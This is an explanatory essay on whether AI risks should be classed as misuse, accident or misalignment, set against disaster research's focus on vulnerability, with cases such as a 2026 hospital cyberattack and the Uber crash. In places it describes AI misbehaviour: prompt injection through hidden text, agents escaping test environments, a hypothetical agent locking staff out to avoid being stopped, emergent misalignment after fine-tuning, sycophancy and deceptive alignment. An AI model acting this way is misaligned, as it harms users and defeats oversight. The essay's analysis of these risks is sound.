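# Should AI risks be sorted into misuse, accident and misalignment?

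## The three categories of AI risk and the challenge from disaster research

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm, from a wrong medical answer to the loss of human control over very capable machines. Researchers, companies and governments usually sort these harms by cause. In the most familiar version, a harm is misuse if a person intended it, an accident if nobody did, and misalignment if the AI system was pursuing something its developers did not want. Disaster researchers have argued since the 1970s that a harmful event explains little unless we also consider the condition of the people and institutions it strikes.

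A cyberattack on 26 October 2026 shows how much the two starting points differ. It hit the University of New Mexico's health system in Albuquerque, where staff got a phone alert telling them to switch off and unplug every desktop computer. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hospital sent ambulances to other health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day. The health system also cancelled appointments at its more than 30 clinics. It runs New Mexico's only Level 1 trauma centre, so the diversion left the state without an emergency department able to treat the most serious injuries, according to ABC News' *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026).

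A ransomware gang, BYOD, claimed the attack that evening. On Tuesday it apologised, saying it had not known that the devices helped patients, and offered the decryption keys for free. It still asked for $2,500 from anyone who wanted their stolen data destroyed. By Wednesday every facility was working again, and the university said it had paid nothing (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*).

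Greig mentions no AI in the attack, but AI misuse, accident or misalignment could each have sent the ambulances to Santa Fe. If the gang had set an AI agent to break into the network, that would be misuse. If the hospital's own AI maintenance tool had pushed out a faulty update and frozen the desktops, that would be an accident. If an AI agent with some harmless task had picked up an aim nobody gave it, and had locked the staff out because they were about to stop it, that would be misalignment.

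Someone using the three categories asks who or what caused the stoppage, while a disaster researcher asks why the hospital could not carry on. Hospital officials said the attack had reached only end-user devices and not the core servers, although the gang claimed access to 36,000 systems, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). If the officials are right, trouble with these devices was enough to turn ambulances away. A disaster researcher would ask why emergency care depended on them so heavily, and why a whole state depended on one such centre, which also has its only burn unit and treats a large share of its uninsured. The gang's motives have no bearing on either question and little bearing on one of the remedies. On the day of the attack, the White House announced a six-month pilot for rural hospitals that includes physical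 backup devices, so that an affected hospital can keep giving critical care. Those devices would be about as useful after a faulty update as after an extortion attempt.

### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy sorts risks into categories by a stated criterion. One reason to build one is to find risks that nobody has thought about. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers existing lists into a single database, which by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Comparing the lists revealed gaps, with only 7% of the frameworks covering risks from several AI systems interacting and 3% covering the welfare of AI systems themselves. The comparison also showed that people used the same word for different things. For example, "privacy" could refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

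Taxonomies also divide up work. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for AI audits, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling (working out what an adversary would try) and quality assurance (checking that a product works in ordinary use) are different disciplines. People who are good at one may be mediocre at the other.

The strongest reason for keeping the three AI categories is probably that they call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups risks by the measures that would reduce them. When the user is the adversary, a developer can restrict access, train the model to refuse, watch for abuse and guard the model against theft. When the AI system is the adversary, the developer needs better oversight during training and, in case that fails,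 controls like those a company uses against an untrustworthy insider. When there is no adversary, the developer can reduce much of the risk through ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged release and keeping the system away from extreme stakes.

Reducing one risk can also increase another. An aligned system does what its user wants, and some users want terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment need not do so in principle. The hedge is appropriate because the claim is about systems that do not exist yet. Still, if they are even partly right, a developer who treated both problems simply as "safety" could make one worse while fixing the other.

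*Risk Decomposition*, an early web chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), sorts risks by "who is responsible". It holds humans responsible for misuse, and AI systems acting independently of human intentions responsible for misalignment. The chapter acknowledges that when harms emerge from AI's interaction with markets or politics, responsibility is spread across so many actors that the causes are hard to identify.

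These jobs do not all need the same categories. A prosecutor has to establish what BYOD meant to do, but an engineer can keep the operating theatres open through the next outage without knowing that. Anyone who criticises the three categories therefore has to say which of these jobs they do not suit.

### The terms

Misuse is harm from an AI system that a person deliberately directs towards harm, as when a hacker uses one to attack a power company. An accident is harm that nobody intended and that the system was not aiming at. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not realise that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. Misalignment is an AI system acting on aims or dispositions that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Their example is a system that gives confident answers which survive human checking, although the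 system knows they are wrong. (They use "know" very broadly, so that it takes in a bias the model has merely absorbed in training.)

Many authors add structural risk, which arises from incentives, competition and interaction between actors, so changing one actor's behaviour would leave most of the risk in place. For example, if every company skimps on safety tests because its rivals do, one company testing thoroughly would not reduce the risk much.

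The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes an official vocabulary for disasters, *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*. The UN General Assembly adopted the report behind it in February 2017. A power cut on an ordinary street can illustrate its main terms.

The power cut is the hazard, meaning an event or process that could cause harm. UNDRR's *Hazard* entry includes human activity as well as natural processes, so a cyberattack or a failing AI system counts, but armed conflict does not. Exposure means the people, assets and systems that a hazard can reach, here every house on the line. It is usually defined geographically. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the UN's disaster information site PreventionWeb, refers to people, housing and infrastructure in hazard-prone areas.

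Vulnerability means the conditions that make those exposed to a hazard more likely to be harmed and less able to cope and recover. In a power cut, a man who breathes with the help of an electric oxygen machine and has no spare battery is vulnerable. His neighbour, who has a torch and a gas stove, is equally exposed but hardly vulnerable. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) entry traces such conditions to physical, social, economic and environmental factors, and the man may well have no spare battery because he can't afford one.

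Capacity is the resources and organisation a society uses to cope with harm and adapt to it, such as the electricity company's list of customers on medical devices, or a neighbour's generator. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For example, a street is resilient if everyone gets safely through a night without power and life is back to normal by breakfast. The UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* adds that recovery should be "timely and efficient" and should preserve essential structures and functions.

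In the *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* a disaster is the serious disruption that results when hazardous events interact with exposure, vulnerability and capacity. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* page compresses the thought into a line:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

This formula shows how the factors relate more than it calculates risk, since vulnerability has no agreed unit. But because the factors are multiplied, reducing any one of them far enough reduces the risk, whatever happens to the others.

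Misuse, accident and misalignment all fall under the first factor, hazard, as kinds of hazard or kinds of origin for one. An analyst who knows that an event was misuse knows something about where it came from, but not whom it could reach or how badly it would harm them. The corresponding remedy is hazard control, which means stopping or weakening the harmful event at its source, for example with safeguards built into a model. In a vulnerability-centred approach, analysts start from who and what would come to harm, and why, and only then ask which hazards could cause that harm.

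### How the AI scheme came about

The division of AI risks into misuse, accident and misalignment is fairly recent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, listed practical research problems under the heading of accidents. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

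That last trick is reward hacking, in which the system meets its objective as written but defeats its purpose. Many people would now call it misalignment. In 2016 it counted as an accident, because the definition depended only on what the designer intended, and the designer had not wanted this. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gave a tactical reason for its framing, arguing that talk of superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives led to needless speculation and that it was better to focus on problems researchers could already experiment on.

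A landmark paper on misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, followed two years later. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted that the safety literature dealt with unintended harm, and said they would address intentional harm across digital, physical and political security. This was more a division of labour than a disagreement, since Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. The 2018 group excluded indirect threats such as mass unemployment, and system-level threats from the interaction of people who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety. Most of these have since been classed as structural or systemic risks.

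Misalignment moved out of the accident category more gradually. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that treated alignment as a separate problem, alongside robustness, monitoring and systemic safety. By 2025, Shah and colleagues were distinguishing misalignment, in which a system knowingly goes against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it does not realise what it is doing. They separate the two because defending against an adversary requires different tools from coping with a complicated world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) accordingly lists reward hacking under misalignment, so the robot with its vision switched off would now count as a case of misalignment rather than an accident.

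The 2016 list, which sorted problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong, drew a different kind of criticism. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of those problems with real cases and examined what existing frameworks did not adequately address in each case.

### The schemes in use now

Three current schemes give a fair idea of the range. The most official comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The second comes from Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems. Grey and Segerie wrote the third as a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety Atlas*.

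| Scheme | A person means harm | Nobody means harm and the system is not aiming at it | The system pursues unwanted aims | No single actor is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | Malicious use | Malfunctions: reliability challenges | Malfunctions: loss of control | Systemic risks |
| Google DeepMind (Shah and colleagues) | Misuse | Mistakes | Misalignment | Structural risks |
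| AI Safety Atlas (Grey and Segerie) | Misuse | No category; accidents are a "risk amplifier" | Misalignment | Systemic risks |

The columns are a rough fit, and the schemes differ mainly in the middle two. Bengio and colleagues keep accident and misalignment together, much as the 2016 paper did, but call them "malfunctions", which suggests a broken machine. Grey and Segerie treat accidents, competitive pressure and corporate indifference as factors that make every other risk more likely and more severe. Labels vary even within one organisation. Google DeepMind (2025) called the third area "accidents" in the blog post announcing the DeepMind paper, while the paper calls it "mistakes".

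None of the three uses exactly the headings misuse, accident and misalignment, and few other schemes do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several alternatives. One has malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Another has misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance. A third separates accidents and misuse from misaligned goals. The "standard" split is a family of schemes that sort risks by cause but list different causes.

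Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. For 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction of people and machines. That figure reflects how authors describe risks, and the share could be higher or lower among actual harms.

These documents do give vulnerability some attention. Bengio and colleagues have a chapter on building societal resilience, and Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them. But both address vulnerability only among the remedies, after they have sorted the risks into categories.

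This leaves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the categories are distinct enough that two careful people would classify the same incident the same way, whether they mislead by drawing money and attention towards some causes and away from others, and whether an analysis that began with vulnerability would serve better. Answering one does not settle the others. Overlapping categories may still be useful. Shah and colleagues call theirs "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" but use them because they point to remedies. Distinct categories could still mislead if they were based on the wrong distinctions. Starting with vulnerability might be no better, since someone can know that a hospital cannot run without its desktops and still not know how to train a model that won't interfere with them.

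## Where misuse, accident and misalignment begin and end

Calling a harm misuse, an accident or misalignment is a claim about what the user, the developer or, in a loose sense, the AI system intended. In hard cases, though not in easy ones, the label often depends on whose intentions one considers first.

### Whose intention counts

Shah and colleagues give unusually exact definitions. In misuse, a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Using the system includes modifying or deploying it, as well as asking it for something. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, their word for an accident, the system produces a short run of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that the outputs would have consequences the developer did not intend. To count as a mistake, the harm must also be something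 the user did not want.

So long as the developer did not want the harm, two yes-or-no questions settle most cases:

| | The system knew | The system did not know |
|---|---|---|
| The user meant harm | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse |
| The user meant no harm | Misalignment | Mistake |

Shah and colleagues illustrate the overlap in the top-left cell with a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. But their definitions, taken literally, also overlap in a more ordinary case, when someone tricks a chatbot into writing malware and the chatbot's internal workings register that it is malware. Most people would just call that misuse. Using both labels does little harm here, because the developer has reason both to watch for such users and to ask why the model's training to refuse them failed.

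Categories in other schemes overlap because they are based on several criteria. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists five risk areas, including misuse and crime, critical systems, and catastrophic and existential risks. Misuse is a cause, a critical system is a target and catastrophe is a degree of severity. An AI-assisted attack that permanently brought down several countries' power grids could fit all three.

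DeepMind's definitions also leave gaps, since no cell in the table covers harm that the developer wants. If a state trains its own system to track down dissidents, the definitions don't count this as misuse, because the state is the developer and intends the harm. They don't count it as misalignment either, because the system does what the state wants. This is odd, though understandable in a paper about what developers can do. Grey and Segerie avoid the problem by counting states and corporations among those who can misuse AI, and by leaving the developer's wishes out of the definition.

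A slow harm can slip through as well. Suppose an insurer's AI system underprices flood cover a little every day for two years and never registers the error. That is too long a run of outputs to be a mistake. Yet replacing one system would have prevented the loss, so it isn't a structural risk by DeepMind's short definition either. (A longer discussion in the same paper, which stresses how slowly structural risks build up, might let it in.)

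The most difficult part is deciding what a system "knew". Shah and colleagues ask whether the reason for the harmful output is intrinsic or extrinsic to the system. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the model or its training. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small program, to read it off the model's internal activity, even if the model can't put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about. In their example, a system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it, which counts as a mistake. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the model had registered it, the same joke would presumably count as misalignment.

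Someone with full access to the model and a good probe could therefore observe the difference, at least in principle, but a journalist or a hospital usually has neither. The labels can also change with new evidence. Shah and colleagues class an AI system's advice to add glue to pizza so that the cheese sticks as a mistake, because the system had failed to recognise that a post was sarcastic. If a probe later showed that the system had represented the sarcasm, the same advice might have to be reclassified as misalignment.

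### Five borderline cases

The dictator in the table below is hypothetical, but the other four cases have happened in some form. In 2026, lawsuits alleged that a chatbot had encouraged users' delusions, and AI developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and entered other systems.

| Case | If it is misuse | If it is an accident | If it is misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document redirect an AI agent | Whoever planted the text meant harm. Detect and block planted text. | The agent took the text for its user's wishes. Limit its permissions and check its actions before they run. | The agent registered that a stranger wrote the text and obeyed anyway. Improve oversight in training. |
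| Narrow fine-tuning produces broad misbehaviour | Someone chose the data to get a vicious model. Restrict who can fine-tune and screen the data. | A customer wanted only a narrow skill. Stop training earlier and test for side effects. | The model has acquired harmful dispositions. Retrain it, and restrict it meanwhile. |
| A would-be dictator's AI escapes their control | The dictator wanted to seize power. Keep powerful models out of any one person's hands. | The AI misunderstood an order. Test it and release it in stages. | The AI pursued aims of its own. Improve oversight and control. |
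| A chatbot feeds a user's delusion | Hardly applies, since the user meant no harm. | The chatbot had no sign that the user was ill. Have it look for signs and point to human help. | Training rewarded agreement. Change what training rewards. |
| AI agents leave a test environment and enter other systems | Someone directed them at those systems. Restrict and log access. | The agents took the outside systems for part of the test. Repair the barrier and mark it clearly. | The agents registered the boundary and crossed it. Repair the barrier, and retrain before release. |

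An agent reading a web page for its user may encounter hidden instructions, written in white text on a white background, to forward the user's emails. It is natural to call this misuse by the attacker who wrote them, although DeepMind's definition depends on what the user intends, and here the user is the victim. A developer who thinks of misuse as a problem of bad customers will close accounts, which won't stop an attacker who doesn't need one. Slattery and colleagues list attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, separately from malicious use of AI, which is probably more helpful to the engineer who has to fix the weakness. Limiting what the agent may do with the user's emails would help whichever label is right.

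In the dictator example, the classification depends largely on who built the system. If a general steals a company's model to plan a coup, and the model then takes over the command network for itself, the theft and the coup are misuse and the takeover is misalignment. But if the general commissioned the model, the general is in effect the developer. DeepMind's scheme then no longer covers the coup. It covers only the takeover, as a failure to do what the general wanted, and engineers who fixed only that failure would give a dictator an obedient system. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between alignment and misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

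How to classify the delusion case depends on what information the chatbot had. Shah and colleagues put sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, under misalignment. They cite an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and said whether they liked the argument. The model's verdict matched the user's 80% of the time. One likely reason is that the people who rated answers during training preferred answers that agreed with them. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened man that his neighbours are reading his thoughts may have the same flaw.

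But the harm also depends on his illness, and on the first evening the chatbot may have had no more information about that than about the funeral. After three weeks of conversation, it has plenty. The same kind of reply could therefore be a mistake on the first evening and misalignment three weeks later.

When an agent gets out of its test environment, developers should repair the barrier however they classify the escape. Insider-threat controls meant for a misaligned system, such as restricted access and monitoring, would also stop an agent that had mistaken a real server for part of the exercise. The classification matters more when developers decide what to do with the model. An agent that didn't notice the boundary may only need clearer information about it, but one that knowingly crossed it might do so again where the barrier is weaker.

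### Fine-tuning that goes too far

The fine-tuning case has the most experimental evidence. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, then asked it about unrelated subjects. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model said it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. A copy trained on secure code gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

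It happened 6% of the time on the 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The better-known figure, 20%, is for eight questions that they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models from four families, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and, for comparison, twice on secure code, using different random starting points. They gave the models 240 half-finished sentences that did not invite a harmful ending, and another AI model scored the endings from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code, and with ending the friendship after training on secure code.

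GPT-4o became misaligned again, with the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. But only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one run.

Models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly harmful, so training could be stopped in between. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the broader misbehaviour and kept at least 90% of the narrow skill. In the other two, it would have kept 87% and 75%. Nobody outside OpenAI can stop GPT-4o's training partway, but a much lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed about three quarters of the effect with very little loss of skill.

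Later experiments make the effect look less simple. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and finds no clear relationship between the effect and model size. Deception rose fairly consistently, but models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the improvement came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the model into misalignment and back repeatedly.

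These experiments also give mixed evidence on whether one can tell what a model "knew" by looking inside it. *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is a measurable signal, but it is still far from a probe that could settle a dispute about a particular answer.

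The fine-tuned model is misaligned by DeepMind's definition, because its harmful answers come from bad training data and so have an intrinsic reason. Yet the remedy, stopping training early, is ordinary engineering of the kind one would expect for an accident. Schreiber and Goldstein accordingly describe the effect as an avoidable by-product of training. A careless programmer and a malicious one could also get the same result by training the same model on the same examples. The first case would be an accident and the second misuse, but an investigator who had only the model could not tell which had occurred.

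### How consistently people apply the labels

With definitions this loose, careful people will probably disagree about how to classify real cases. Slattery and colleagues' AI Risk Repository, the largest attempt to classify AI risks by cause, uses separate fields for entity (human or AI), intent, and timing (before or after deployment) instead of the three categories. It classifies a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if the harm is an unexpected one. Each field also has an "Other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

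Slattery and colleagues began with a scheme that Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, tried it on a sample of risks and revised it over three rounds until the categories were stable. One person coded each risk and took doubtful cases to the team. They followed the wording of the original sources and tried not to guess at the intended meaning. Of 1,725 risks, 1,480 had enough detail to code. The figures below come from their March 2026 paper, which covers the version of the database described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

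| Field | Shares | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

The 21% figure for "Other" in the paper's main text covers only the entity field, and the detailed breakdown gives 20% for that field. "Other" is 30% in the intent field, which matters more for telling misuse from accident.

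The fields correspond very roughly to misuse, accident and misalignment. About 23% of the published risks are caused intentionally by a human, which corresponds to misuse. At least 8% are caused intentionally by an AI system, which is the nearest thing to misalignment. Unintentional risks of every kind, the closest match for accidents, make up 35%. About a third of the risks fit none of the three categories.

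Even this translation is imperfect, because coders can disagree about whose goal counts. A cleaning robot that switches off its own vision to avoid seeing mess is doing what its reward favours, so one coder could call the outcome intentional. Another could call it unintentional, because the robot's designers did not expect it.

Real incidents look much easier to classify. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to label incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, with the same three fields. The tool attributes 699 incidents to AI systems, 281 to humans and only eight to "Other", and labels 560 unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 "Other". Some of this clarity is probably genuine, since a news story about one car crash has more detail than a paragraph about car crashes in general. But a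 language model that has to choose a label may also choose one when the case is unclear.

The tool probably often labeled the software as the cause of an incident but based the intent label on the person using it, as it might with a deepfake scam. Even if every incident attributed to a human was also labeled intentional, the totals leave at least 127 that were labeled both intentional and caused by an AI system. Taken literally, those labels would mean that AI systems did harm in each case as an expected result of their own goals, which is less likely.

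Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent people can apply their fields consistently. A pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) provides limited evidence, since it covered only ten incidents. Two experts coded the incidents separately, then discussed their differences to reach a consensus. Their initial agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, measured by a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. On the causal fields, all eight language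 models in the pilot matched the consensus more often than the experts had initially matched each other. This is encouraging for the models, but it suggests that the fields may not guide human experts clearly enough.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, had pairs of experts code 2,285 incidents from news reports and got a much better kappa of 0.74. But the experts were reviewing labels that a language model had already filled in, which probably made them more likely to agree. The scheme also had no "Other" option for cause, so coders had to put mixed cases in a single category. The kappa also covers a whole set of labels, so it can hide low agreement on one category. For example, in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, two annotators had an overall kappa of 0.76 but only 0.17 on one type of response.

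In RiskNet, the largest model trained for the task agreed with the experts on timing for 93% of incidents, entity for 82% and intent for 79%. Timing is easy because almost everything that makes the news happens after deployment. In the AI Incident Database, 958 of the 988 coded incidents happened then. Timing is also the least useful of the three fields for separating misuse from accident.

People also disagree on simpler questions. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judged whether an incident matched a given risk, such as injury by an autonomous vehicle. The average kappa between pairs of human raters was 0.56 for autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. None of these studies asked independent coders to choose between misuse, accident and misalignment on cases as awkward as the five above. I expect agreement on those cases to be lower.

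### Which borders matter for choosing a remedy

A distinction can be useful even if its borders are fuzzy. Grey and Segerie accept that the risks are "not cleanly separable" and that most real cases will combine several causes, but they keep their categories because these help to explain the risks and show where someone could intervene. Shah and colleagues' rule for mixed cases is to apply the remedies for each risk involved.

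That rule works well when the remedies are compatible and easy to apply. A company can filter planted text, limit its agent's permissions and improve its training together, without deciding what to call the attack. The rule fails when a remedy for one problem makes another worse, and in those cases the label is worth arguing about.

The border between mistakes and misalignment is the clearest example. More capable systems make fewer mistakes, and Shah and colleagues call greater capability a major part of the remedy. But greater capability also contributes to the risk that worries them most, deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal its developers do not share and behaves well while they are checking. A developer who mistook a deceptive system for an error-prone one and made it more capable would increase the danger. Realistic tests also tend to catch error-prone systems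 but may miss deceptive ones.

The border between misuse and accident matters because criminals adapt to safeguards. People who want to build weapons may get better at evading a filter after an engineer installs it, while faulty sensor readings do not. A safety test that samples ordinary use can therefore be adequate for accidents but nearly worthless for misuse. As the dictator example shows, it also matters whether the adversary is the user or the system.

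In other cases, people can act before deciding which label applies. An engineer can repair a test environment without establishing what the escaped agent had represented, and a company fine-tuning a model can stop training early without deciding whether the side effects are misalignment. In the delusion case, the developer can change what training rewards and teach the chatbot to notice signs of illness. But if people talk to an agreeable chatbot for longer, the company will still have a commercial reason to prefer one.

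## The objection that causes lie behind the last actor

A commercial reason like that is hard to place in the three categories. The company means no harm, and even if it switched to a blunter chatbot, a rival could win over the users who had liked the old one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, turned cases like this into a general objection. At the time most people split AI risk in two, and "accident" took in what many now call misalignment. The argument has four steps:

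1. Misuse and accident both tend to pick out the last step before the harm, which is either the person who misused the system or the system that behaved in an unintended way.
2. Policy then concentrates on that step, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment.
3. The chain of causes is often much longer, and often the risk would stay about the same if that one person had behaved differently.
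4. People should therefore also ask how AI changes the situations in which others make decisions, and how those situations affect the way people build and use AI.

The objection depends mostly on the third step, which is where the idea of structural risk comes from. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off. They offer this perspective as a complement to the misuse and accident perspectives.

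Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example from before AI is the outbreak of the First World War. In 1914 European armies mobilised by rail, and their schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to cause the war and to widen it, although many of the decisions were defensive and the governments were unsure of one another's plans. Nobody had misused the railways, and they worked as intended. A more cautious general in one country would still have faced the other countries' mobilisation schedules. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example is better as an illustration of a structural cause than as proof of one.

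AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after a surprise attack. If AI helped one country track another's submarines and missiles, the second country might fear losing them and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI systems. Someone who looked only for a misused or malfunctioning system would find nothing, even though AI had made the war more likely.

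### The Uber crash

Competition in turn influences the design of AI systems. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car had detected her early enough to brake and that engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

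The official investigation, which ended nine months after that article, showed that the commentators who blamed the vision system were partly right. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But it classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in case of a false alarm.

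The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber had disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17, and in the other three it cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph.

Uber and Volvo said this system was switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands from two systems. Drawing on employees' accounts and supporting documents, Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive on a test ride planned for around April. Both accounts could be true. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's brake on, so the technical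 problem was real but could be solved. Competitive pressure may explain why nobody had solved it sooner.

If one person had behaved differently that night, the risk would probably have been lower. The car's human operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

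Replacing that operator, though, would have changed little across the whole fleet, because the replacement would have had the same dull job with as little supervision. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras pointed at the operators. Research consistently finds that people are very bad at watching for the rare failures of a machine that usually works.

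Uber as a company, however, could have reduced the risk on its own, and after the crash it did. If a structural risk is one that survives a change in any one actor's behaviour, then whether this was a structural risk depends on whether the "one actor" is an employee or a company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is a good reply to people who would simply fire the operator, but a weaker example of a risk that nobody could have reduced alone.

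The crash also counts against the second step of the argument. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, which is about as close to the last step as possible. Yet its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The NTSB addressed its new recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials, and Uber. For example, it recommended that the regulator make developers submit safety assessments and that Arizona have experts review each company's plan before granting a permit. Investigators can evidently name a last step and still aim their remedies at earlier causes, so the categories may encourage people to concentrate on the last step but do not force them to.

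International competition is a harder case because no regulator has authority over the competing countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. Careful engineers in one country could make such weapons less prone to accidents, but they could not remove the competitive pressure to build them.

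### The quarrel over "accident"

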